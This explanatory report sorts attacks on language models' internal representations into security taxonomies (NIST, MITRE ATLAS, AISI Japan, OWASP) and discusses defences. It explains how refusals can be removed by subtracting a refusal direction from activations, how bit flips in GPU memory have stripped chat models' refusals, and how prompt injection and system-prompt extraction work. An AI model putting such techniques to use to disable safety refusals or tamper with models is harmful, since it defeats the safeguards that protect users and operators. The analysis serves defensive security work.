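# Attacks on the internal representations of AI models: taxonomy and defences

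## What internal representations are and how an attacker can change them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns text into lists of numbers, puts those lists through a fixed series of arithmetic steps, and ends with a probability for every word that might come next. The intermediate lists are the model's internal representations, which encode an input, or a concept such as danger or politeness, inside the model's layers. Users don't see these lists, but the model computes its answer from them, so an attacker who can change them can change the answer. For example, the attacker could make a chat model comply with a request that it would normally refuse.

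Security researchers disagree about how to classify attacks on a model's internal representations. Some group them with older kinds of attack on AI, while others treat them as a separate kind. Settling the question requires some knowledge of what these representations are and where an attacker can access them.

### Weights, activations and layers

Weights are the parameters a model learns during training. They stay fixed while the model runs and are the same for every user and prompt. An activation is the value of an internal representation during one run, so it depends on the prompt and normally disappears when the run ends. In a spreadsheet, the weights would be the constants in the formulas, and the activations would be the values the cells show once someone enters data.

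A layer is one stage of the calculation. The simplest layer multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W to produce h = Wx. Real layers add a nonlinear step, and large models stack dozens of layers.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, write a layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

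h′ = h + attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and transforms the information already there. Each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" to this addition. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

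An attacker's vector is added to that sum like any other contribution. If it is added after layer 10, it stays in the total that layer 11 and all later layers work from, and the total doesn't show which part came from where. The vector can still be detectable. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes showed awareness of a concept that researchers had injected into their activations, without having been trained to do so.

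There is one more place where activations live. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and each new token needs information from the earlier ones. Attention supplies it through three vectors per token, a query, a key and a value. Comparing the new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens gives a set of proportions that sum to one, and attention returns the average of the values in those proportions. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, the software stores them for reuse, and that store is the key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) distinguishes two phases. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache; during decoding it processes only the newest token and appends one more key and value in each layer. (Some designs store a single compressed vector per token and rebuild the keys and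 values from it, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes.)

According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), the key-value cache only saves recomputation. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream by a fixed multiplication, and when the researchers discarded the cache and recomputed everything, they got identical tokens. An attacker can still exploit the cache because the software does not normally recompute it, so a changed entry stays there and affects every later token that attends to it. The researchers also replaced the entire residual stream at one layer with the stream from a different run. Whichever layer they chose, the output probabilities became exactly those of the other run, so an attacker who controls the whole stream at one layer can determine the output without using the prompt.

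### Why a concept can be a direction

Rather than swap the whole state, an attacker would usually prefer to change one aspect of it, such as the tendency to refuse, and leave the rest alone. This requires that aspect to have a definite place among the numbers that make up the state.

Models mostly don't represent each concept with a single number. Individual neurons (single entries in a vector) often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model encodes more concepts than its vectors have entries, so the concepts have to share entries. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise even when a model has enough entries for all its concepts.

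A better guess, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the same geometry applies to a list of several thousand, although nobody can picture that space. Under the hypothesis, a concept's strength in a given activation is roughly how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. To measure this, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (1, 0), that gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. One activation can extend far along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single input scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on "Matterhorn" as well.

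*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that models represent concepts as directions back to word vectors from 2013. In those vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", so the same direction led from the male word to the female one in both pairs. One possible reason training produces this arrangement is efficiency. The next layer begins by multiplying with its weights, which is the same multiply-and-add sum as above, so it can read a concept from a direction in a single step. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative. There are also theoretical results, but the main ones cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch.

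The evidence supports little more than the claim that a concept can be a direction. Some concepts are not directions. The same survey lists models in which the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a spiral. For others, researchers find a direction only when they test for the right concept. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, probes (small classifiers that read activations) for white and black stones were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, but an attacker needs a direction that the model uses to produce its output. Lee and colleagues conclude that any claim about a linear representation has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Attackers face the same restriction, since a direction found in one model may not exist in another.

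### Subtracting two averages

The cheapest way to find a direction uses two piles of prompts, one with the trait in question and one without. A researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and subtracts:

v = (mean of the activations with the trait) − (mean of the activations without it)

Every prompt also has a topic, a length and a tone, but if both piles contain about the same mixture of these, their effects cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Matched pairs make this easier to see, because the difference between the averages then equals the average of the differences within the pairs, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes. The method needs little data. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used 20 pairs per trait, each consisting of the same prompt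 with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase.

For example, a model might produce four activations with two entries each. Two come from prompts that it refuses, (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two from prompts that it answers, (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 1.5). The averages are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), so their difference is v = (2, 0). The second entry varies between prompts but is unrelated to refusal here, and it cancels in the subtraction.

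Steering puts v to use. While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations at the chosen layer:

h_new = h + αv

A positive α increases the trait, and a negative α reduces it. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. When the trait is refusal, v gives the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which the strength of the activation tracks whether a chat model refuses a request. Experiments on refusal have found that pushing activations along this direction can have strong effects. Steering requires no retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

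The subtraction returns a vector whether or not the model has any such concept, so it is easy to trust the method too much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers two checks on what the averages don't show: whether the two groups of activations separate along the line through their means, and whether the differences within individual pairs all point roughly the same way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the averages had no meaningful relation to how well steering worked. Increasing α also has limits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the effect was roughly proportional to α between −1 and 1 and tapered off at larger magnitudes.

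Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may act on several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through an unintended pathway, so its success does not explain the behaviour. This is a serious flaw for someone trying to understand a model, but an attacker can accept it as long as the model stops refusing and nothing else looks odd.

### Attacks that already have names

Most known attacks on AI models do not write to activations directly, and they have established names. Most of the definitions below are close to those in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

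Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Model poisoning changes a model's parameters, or supplies a model whose parameters are already malicious. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered at run time to make the model err; taxonomies also call this kind of attack evasion. Prompt injection places instructions in a language model's input that override its intended instructions, either in the user's own message or in something else the model reads, such as a web page. Model extraction is a form of model theft that recovers a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour by querying it.

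Model extraction copies the model without changing it. All the other attacks eventually change some internal state, and they differ in where the attacker starts.

### Three routes to one internal state

Suppose a model has a single layer, h = Wx, where the weight matrix W is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. A prompt arrives as x = (2, 1), so h = (2, 1). The model refuses whenever the first entry of h exceeds 1, so it refuses this prompt. An attacker who wants an answer can intervene in three places.

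| Route | What the attacker changes | Resulting h | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input route | The input, from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | The input log |
| Weight route | The first row of W, to zeros | (0, 1) | The checksum of the weights |
| Activation route | h itself, by adding (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | Neither of these |

Each change brings the first entry below 1, which stops the refusal. The rest of this report uses the three names in the left-hand column. Activation tampering means an attack that changes the activations directly and leaves the input and weights unchanged. The vector in the last row is v from the earlier example with α = −1, so this attack is ordinary steering used for a hostile purpose.

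A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever anything in the file does. It helps only if somebody computes it from the weights in use and can compare it with the checksum of a clean original. If an attacker poisoned the model during training, there may be no clean original.

The weight edit and the added vector produce the same h only for this prompt. Suppose the model refuses another prompt more strongly, with x = (4, 1). The edited weights again give (0, 1), but the added vector gives (2, 1) and the model refuses, because a vector of fixed size can be too small. If the attacker instead set the first entry of h to zero at run time, the result would match the weight edit on every prompt.

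Changing the weights can also have the same effect as changing the activations directly. Many layers compute h = Wx + b, where the constant b is part of the weights. Setting b to (−2, 0) does exactly what adding (−2, 0) to h does, on every prompt, but it also changes the checksum. The routes therefore differ in where the attacker writes, but attacks by different routes can have identical effects. A defender who looks only at the model's answers could not tell such attacks apart.

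The named attacks mostly use the first two routes. Adversarial inputs and prompt injection change the input. Model poisoning changes the weights, and data poisoning does so indirectly, through training. A backdoor uses both routes, since the attacker plants it in the weights and a trigger in the input sets it off.

Writing to the key-value cache and adding a hostile steering vector both belong to the activation route. The steering-vector attack that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built falls into the gap in the table because it alters neither the model's weights nor the prompt. By their account, it therefore bypasses both input filters and audits of the weights. It does leave a trace elsewhere, because the vector has to reach the running model, and in their scenario it does so through files that the user has downloaded and checked.

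## The view that existing categories are enough

The most conservative response to attacks on a model's activations is to fit them into the existing categories, even though adding a hostile vector to activations is not poisoning, evasion or prompt injection in the usual sense. On this view, what matters about an attack is the stage at which it happens and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The part of the model that the attack touches is a technical detail that can go in the description.

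The main public taxonomies have no separate category for attacks on internal representations. The argument that existing categories are enough therefore depends mainly on how well these taxonomies work without one.

### The case for sorting by access

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide whom to guard against. A stranger with a web browser can only send prompts, whereas an employee with server access can also edit the weights on disk or write to the activations in memory. Most of the company's possible precautions, from background checks to server permissions, depend on which of the two it is worried about. Whether the employee would target the weights or the activations matters less, since someone who can reach one can often reach the other. Sorting attacks by the access they require keeps the stranger and the employee apart. Sorting them by the part of the model they affect would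 list the employee under both weights and activations, and might put the stranger under activations too, because a well-chosen prompt also changes them.

Categories based on the attacker's access also still apply when model designs change. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks on linear spam filters from 2004 as evasion, along with attacks on modern image classifiers. A linear filter computes a weighted sum of its inputs and has no hidden layers, so a category for internal representations would hardly apply to it. Components also change, and the key-value cache already differs between designs. A category defined by a component needs a new definition when engineers replace that component, whereas "the attacker can change what the model reads" covers a spam filter and a chatbot equally well.

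A new top-level category would also mean re-sorting some of the existing literature. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and they note that different communities already use different terms. They aimed partly to give these communities a common language, including an identification number for each class of attack (evasion is NISTAML.022). Supporters of a new category therefore ought to show that the existing classes go wrong somewhere.

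### NIST's five dimensions

The NIST taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

AI systems are either predictive, assigning a label or a number to their input as a spam filter does, or generative, producing text, images or other content. Their main stages are training and deployment.

Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information, which here includes the model's weights and architecture as well as its training data. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. The other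 three goals don't describe this case well, because a user who gets a chat model to answer a forbidden request may leave everyone else's service working and steal no secrets.

For capabilities, the taxonomy has six entries for predictive AI and four for generative AI, with three in common:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or alter training examples | Both |
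| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Both |
| Query access | Send inputs and see what comes back | Both |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs of a deployed model | Predictive |
| Label limit | Alter training examples, but not their labels | Predictive |
| Source code control | Alter the code of the learning algorithm, including third-party libraries | Predictive |
| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that the model will read | Generative |

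The label limit is really a restriction, and it is on the list because outsiders often can't choose labels. For instance, an attacker can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software then labels it malicious or benign.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its normal interface returns, while in a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about it. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. They also count adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box.

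NIST published this edition of the report by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. The publication page lists a corrected file from April and an error notice from June, but no later edition.

### Five familiar attacks in the scheme

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. In NIST's terms this was data poisoning, in which users with training data control violated the system's integrity. The training and deployment stages can also overlap, as when Tay kept training while in service.

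In evasion, the attacker changes the input of a deployed model, again to violate its integrity. The standard example is a road sign with a few black and white stickers placed so that an image classifier misreads it. Criminals have used cruder methods. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

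Model extraction needs only query access, and NIST counts it as an attack on privacy. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carlini and others had only query access to commercial language models. They recovered the size of the models' internal vectors and the complete layer of weights that turns the last internal vector into scores for the possible next tokens. They recovered this layer "up to symmetries", meaning that the only remaining uncertainty was about changes that don't affect the output.

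In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. One common target is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's text and usually keeps hidden. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Extracting the prompt is an attack on privacy. If the user wants a forbidden answer instead, the goal is misuse and the attack is a jailbreak.

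Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. Suppose an attacker emails instructions to someone whose email program includes a model. The model reads the message with the rest of the inbox and forwards private emails to the attacker. The attacker never queried the model and needed only resource control, the ability to change something the model would read. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

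The two kinds of prompt injection, direct and indirect, are good evidence for sorting attacks by the attacker's access. Both put hostile text into the model's context and change its activations, so a classification based on the affected part of the model would give little reason to separate them. The difference matters a great deal to a defender, because an operator can respond to direct injection by banning the user, but when the injection arrives in an email, a ban would punish the victim.

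### The defences that come with the classes

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each class of attack, and most of these defences follow from what the attacker can access. Against data poisoning, they suggest cleaning the training data, recording where it came from and checking downloads against published hashes (checksums that are hard to forge). Against model extraction, operators can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, although a determined attacker can get round both measures. Against prompt injection, developers can train models to prioritise some instructions over others, filter instructions out of third-party text, or design the whole application assuming that some injections will succeed.

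Evasion is an established category of attack, but that has not been enough to produce a reliable defence. Vassilev and colleagues consider three defences promising. Adversarial training uses altered inputs with their correct labels. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent answer, which allows a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Formal verification tries to prove that no small change can alter the output, but it doesn't yet scale to large models. The first two usually reduce accuracy. Many other proposals have failed. In studies that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and used adaptive attacks to break another 13 defences.

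Some of the listed defences already look inside the model. Activation Clustering, a method for finding backdoors, groups training examples by the activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form a separate cluster. On malware classifiers, however, it was ineffective against backdoors that an attacker had planted without changing any labels. Another method stimulates individual neurons and uses the resulting activations to reconstruct the trigger.

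The NIST document, which runs to more than a hundred pages, only briefly mentions interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might identify the features belonging to a backdoor in a poisoned model, and they cite early work on using them to detect anomalous inputs. In these cases, the attacker comes in through the training data, the weights or the input, and the defender reads the activations to find traces of the attack. No NIST attack class involves an attacker writing to the activations. Someone who thinks the existing categories are enough can accept this, because activations may be a good place to look for an attack without defining a separate category of attack.

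### The MITRE and Japanese catalogues

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. The technique closest to activation tampering is AML.T0018. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reprints the ATLAS definitions. According to its entry *Manipulate AI Model*, an adversary who uses this technique directly manipulates a model to change its behaviour or introduce malicious code, which "gives the adversary a persistent change in the system".

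The technique has three sub-techniques:

- Changes to the weights come under AML.T0018.000, which MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* defines broadly. The attacker may edit the weights directly, train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or interfere with its training in some other way.
- Changes to the structure of the calculation come under AML.T0018.001. The examples in MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Model Architecture* include adding or removing layers, adding operations before or after the model, and inserting a second network that changes the behaviour for certain inputs.
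- Malicious code inside a model file comes under AML.T0018.002. As MITRE D3FEND's *Embed Malware* explains, some file formats can run code when a user loads them, and the model itself may go on working normally.

MITRE D3FEND lists corrupting a dataset as a separate technique, *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020). The same poisoning campaign can therefore fall under two technique numbers, one for the data and one for the resulting model.

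These definitions may soon change. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a recent project with industry helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Users can now filter the list by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones, which makes it easier to include an attack shown only in the laboratory without suggesting that it is common.

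The third catalogue comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) is the second edition, from April 2026, of a guide that first appeared in March 2025. For the new edition, the institute reviewed papers from four large security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them. It sorts attacks into 12 types according to the surface on which they mainly act:

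| Surface | Types of attack |
|---|---|
| Training | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| Model | Code injection, post-training model manipulation, side-channel |
| Input | Evasion, energy-latency, prompt injection, knowledge poisoning |
| Output | Model extraction, training and reference information gathering, prompt stealing |

Energy-latency attacks use inputs designed to waste computing time. Knowledge poisoning plants false material in a database that the model consults. Post-training model manipulation means harmful fine-tuning, unlearning (making a model forget something) or pruning (removing parts of it).

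AISI Japan's guide gives five examples of what an attacker might target on the model surface: model files, weights, loading mechanisms, runtime memory and the interfaces for updating a model. Activations exist in runtime memory, so attacks on them already fit in the same category as attacks on the weights.

The matching type of attack is the side-channel attack. The term usually means inferring a secret from something like a computer's power consumption or timing. AISI Japan uses it more widely, to cover both monitoring and interfering with the environment in which a model runs. In one of its examples, an attack that used access to a graphics processor's memory made an image classifier malfunction. That memory normally holds activations as well as weights, so the category extends to attacks on memory where activations are stored, but the example doesn't show that anyone has tampered with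 activations there.

### Cisco's framework and Article 15

Cisco, the network equipment company where two of the NIST authors work, published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in 2025. It follows the same general pattern, with the attacker's objectives at the top and techniques below them.

The European Union has put similar categories into law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists the attacks that providers should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some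 high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Activation tampering isn't among the named attacks, but the general duty would cover an outsider who used it to alter a system's output. The duty would not obviously cover a user who tampers with a copy of a model on their own computer, since that user isn't a third party breaking into someone else's system.

### The three routes in each scheme

The existing schemes have several names for attacks through a model's inputs or weights. None of the definitions discussed here mentions activation tampering by name, so the entries for attacks through activations are interpretations of those definitions.

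| Scheme | Input route | Weight route | Activation route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Evasion, direct and indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning, model poisoning | No class of attack; resource control and source code control are the nearest capabilities |
| MITRE ATLAS | Evasion, prompt injection | Poison Training Data, Poison AI Model | Modify AI Model Architecture, if the change persists |
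| AISI Japan | Evasion, energy-latency, prompt injection, knowledge poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning, post-training model manipulation | Side-channel, if the attacker interferes with runtime memory |
| Article 15 | Adversarial examples | Data poisoning, model poisoning | The general duty only |

### Where the wording doesn't fit

Suppose someone removes a chat model's refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations while it runs. This attack is easy to classify on most of NIST's dimensions. The system is generative and the stage is deployment. The goal is misuse if the attacker is the user, and probably integrity if the attacker is someone else. The attacker needs close to white-box knowledge, since finding the direction requires access to the activations of this model or an identical copy.

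This attack is hard to classify by the attacker's capability. Vassilev and colleagues describe model control as the ability to modify the model's parameters, none of which this attack changes. Model poisoning doesn't fit either, because their glossary defines it as an attack that uses model control and places all poisoning in the training stage.

Two other capabilities, resource control and source code control, come closer. The glossary defines resource control as control over external resources that a model consumes while in use. Read literally, that includes a file containing a steering vector. However, Vassilev and colleagues use the capability only for indirect prompt injection, and filtering instructions out of text does not stop a steering vector, which is a list of numbers. Source code control fits in part, because a program has to add the vector and the definition covers third-party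 libraries. But this capability appears only on the list for predictive AI, and its definition concerns the code of the learning algorithm, not the software that runs a finished model.

When attacks are classified by both stage and access, there is no clear class for an attacker who changes the model itself during deployment. The existing classes cover attackers who control the data during training (data poisoning), the model during training (model poisoning), or the input during deployment (evasion or prompt injection).

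The same gap affects attacks on weights. An attacker who flips a few bits of the weights in a running server's memory has the capability of model control, but the glossary ties poisoning to training. The main text is looser and describes model poisoning as modifying "the trained ML model". The taxonomy therefore lacks a combination of two properties it already uses, which is a smaller fault than lacking a whole dimension.

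The word "persistent" in ATLAS makes Modify AI Model Architecture hard to apply to some of these attacks. The technique describes a steering vector fairly well if the software adds it on every run. The vector persists, even though each activation it changes soon disappears, and it is an extra operation in the model's calculation. A single write to the key-value cache is harder to place, because nothing about the system is different once the software clears the cache. MITRE may mention persistence as a usual result of the technique and not as a condition for it, but a security team looking for the right number for an incident report would not find that reading obvious.

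The mismatch therefore covers only part of the activation route, and it is clearest for temporary writes. A vector that stays in place fits ATLAS reasonably well. It also nearly fits NIST's definition of model control, because it has the same effect as a bias, which is a parameter.

### Widening the definitions

Someone who thinks the existing categories are enough can accept all this and propose changing the wording. NIST could define model control as the ability to modify a model's parameters, or the values it computes from them while it runs. MITRE could drop the word "persistent" or add a fourth sub-technique for changes at run time. None of these changes would require a new top-level category.

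The taxonomies have already adapted in this way several times. When generative AI brought jailbreaks and poisoned web pages, Vassilev and colleagues added a goal and a capability and kept their other dimensions. The closest precedent is the Japanese guide, whose second edition widened two existing types to cover related attacks. The first edition had a type called Rowhammer, after a specific technique for disturbing the contents of memory chips. AISI Japan renamed it "side-channel" and extended it to processor caches and graphics memory. It also broadened "adversarial fine-tuning" to "post-training model manipulation".

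Adding a constant vector to a model's activations is equivalent to editing a bias, which is another argument for widening the existing categories. The model behaves identically in either case, and on a company's own server the same employee could make either change, so it would be strange to put the two under different top-level headings.

This reply is weak because the two attacks need different defences. A checksum of the weights reveals the edited bias but not the added vector. NIST's advice on poisoned models mostly covers scanning and inspecting a model before deployment, although it also mentions detecting triggers during use. If NIST only widened the model control category, a reader might conclude that a clean scan also ruled out activation tampering.

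This objection is serious, but it applies to the existing classes too. Model poisoning already includes two different situations. In one, many participants train a shared model and some send malicious updates, which the defender tries to filter out. In the other, a supplier delivers a model that is malicious from the start, and the defender has to inspect it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss these situations separately within one class, and they could do the same for changes at run time. The widened definition would need its own list of defences, however. MITRE's D3FEND is supposed to connect attacks with defences through the "artifacts" they affect, such as files or processes, but it does not yet define any for AML.T0018 or its three sub-techniques.

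A harder objection is that sorting by access can itself separate the activation route from the weight route. The argument for sorting this way assumed that someone who can reach the weights can usually reach the activations, which is plausible for an employee with access to the server. But someone who publishes a steering vector for others to download can change the activations of everyone who uses it, without being able to edit anyone's weights.

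The file is probably best treated as part of the supply chain, meaning the data, models and software that developers take from others. Vassilev and colleagues already include third-party plugins in the supply chain. One of AISI Japan's examples of model poisoning is even closer, as it involves a malicious adapter, a small add-on that adjusts how a model behaves. A malicious steering vector could fit into the same category with little change.

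If MITRE added a fourth sub-technique, activation tampering would have its own number, definition and defences, which is most of what supporters of a new category could ask for. The remaining disagreement would be about its level in the hierarchy. Some researchers divide attacks into those on input space, latent space (the internal representations) and weight space, which puts activation tampering at the top level. The level matters in practice if a security review covers only the main headings, because a sub-technique is easy to overlook. But AISI Japan's guide mentions runtime memory in its description of the model surface, so a reviewer using the guide would come across the subject without a separate heading.

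Even with better wording, it would be unclear whether activation tampering belongs in a taxonomy of attacks on AI at all. Vassilev and colleagues restrict theirs to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to traditional cybersecurity. Overwriting a server's memory could easily count as an attack on the platform, and the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, treats tampering with a running model largely as a conventional security problem. AISI Japan's guide instead covers attacks that intervene in a model's training or inference (the process of running it), and excludes, for example, the theft of a model through a hacked network device. By that rule, activation tampering is included, however the attacker got into the machine.

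## The view that tampering with a running model is ordinary computer security

A security engineer could argue that overwriting a running model's activations is an ordinary intrusion rather than a distinct kind of attack, much like breaking into a bank's database and changing a balance. In both cases the intruder alters data on a server, which looks like a problem for the people who already secure servers.

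An operating system normally stops one program from writing to another program's memory. On this view, an attacker who can write to a running model has already breached the computer it runs on. That attacker could also read every customer's prompts, replace answers before users receive them, or swap the model for a different one. The right defences would then be the usual ones: access control, checksums, digital signatures that show who published a file, and isolation between programs and between customers.

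The argument doesn't cover people who run a released model on their own computers, since they have no need to breach the host. In other cases, the argument depends on whether an attacker must breach the host to change the model's internal states. Several recent experiments suggest that less access can be enough.

### Where the OWASP AI Exchange puts it

*AI Security Overview*, from the AI Exchange run by the software-security non-profit OWASP, divides threats into three groups. Input threats, such as evasion, come from people using the system, and development-time threats, such as data poisoning, arise while someone is building it. "Runtime conventional security threats" are ordinary attacks on a live computer system that have consequences specific to AI. This classification may influence official rules, because the AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for the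 AI Act and another 70 to an international standard on AI security.

OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* includes an entry called "direct runtime model poisoning", which covers attackers who alter a live system's parameters or compromise the model's input or output logic. The guide prescribes access control, checksums and encryption wherever the system stores the parameters, and adds that a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) can help. It prescribes conventional protection against tampering for the input and output logic, for example against someone who intercepts messages between the user and the model.

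The entry doesn't mention activations or the key-value cache, which are neither parameters nor input or output logic. Another entry comes closer. It deals with documents, system prompts and agent memory that the software adds to a model's input, and it recommends recording who wrote each item and verifying it before use. Those controls would suit a key-value cache quite well, but the entry is about material that enters through the input. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore treats the weight route as conventional security, and a reader has to extend the same treatment to the activation route by analogy. (The Japanese guide would put similar attacks on memory under its side-channel category.)

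### What one flipped bit can do

Rowhammer changes memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in long rows of cells. Reading one row thousands of times in quick succession drains charge from nearby rows and occasionally flips a bit there. The attacker reads only their own memory, so there is no forbidden access for the operating system to block.

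How much damage a flip does depends on which bit it hits. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the number is:

± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15)

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^(−1), so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 1.0 × 2^15 = 32,768. When a layer adds up its weighted inputs, a single weight that large can outweigh all the others. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

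*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer works on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The researchers hammered four sections of memory on each of three Nvidia GPUs, for 30 hours per section. An RTX A6000 workstation card produced eight bit flips, while an A100 server card and a laptop RTX 3080 produced none.

They then used four of the flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts per model, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip would hit a different weight. Two of the flips landed on the top bit of an exponent. In the worst attempt, either of these cut the best classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two landed in the fraction and made almost no difference. The attacker was an ordinary user without administrator rights who took turns with the victim on a shared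 GPU that had error correction off.

An operator would soon notice a ruined classifier. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, used bit flips more selectively, to remove a chat model's refusals while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. They estimated which weights mattered most for answering harmful requests, flipped the most useful bit and repeated the search on the altered model, because two flips that each helped on their own could work badly together.

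In ten open models, flipping between 5 and 25 bits produced attack success rates of 80–98%, assuming that any bit in memory could be flipped. On a real A6000 GPU, where very few bits can be flipped, Coalson and colleagues still reached 69–91% on five models, using only two vulnerable locations in the card's memory. They too assumed that the attacker shared the GPU, that error correction was off and that the operating system was uncompromised. The attacker also knew the model's weights, although the same flips often worked on related models.

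Nvidia recommends turning on error correction as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a much more intense way of hammering, which produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With error correction on, the attack still caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it failed to recognise. A detected error shuts down the GPU's programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds, during which a program can use the corrupted data.

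In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues used such errors to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a program can reach, giving an unprivileged program full control of the host. The attacker changed the memory first and breached the host as a result, which is the reverse of the order that the ordinary-security view assumes. The demonstration took place on a machine without other customers, after about four days of preparation. The attack caused no flips on the tested GPUs that had other kinds of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory used in server cards such as the A100, so it does not show that the largest commercial models are equally exposed.

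### Tampering with the key-value cache

The bit flips in GPUHammer and PrisonBreak changed weights. The key-value cache contains activations, so it is a better test of the activation route.

*CacheTrap* (2025) presents a method for finding a single bit in the cache that, when flipped, reliably triggers behaviour chosen by the attacker. The method requires no access to the weights or the training data. The physical evidence is weaker. According to *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), the CacheTrap researchers reproduced GPUHammer's bit flips in a separate exercise. *BlockJack* also describes an experiment in which Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in a shared part of the cache, but only in software.

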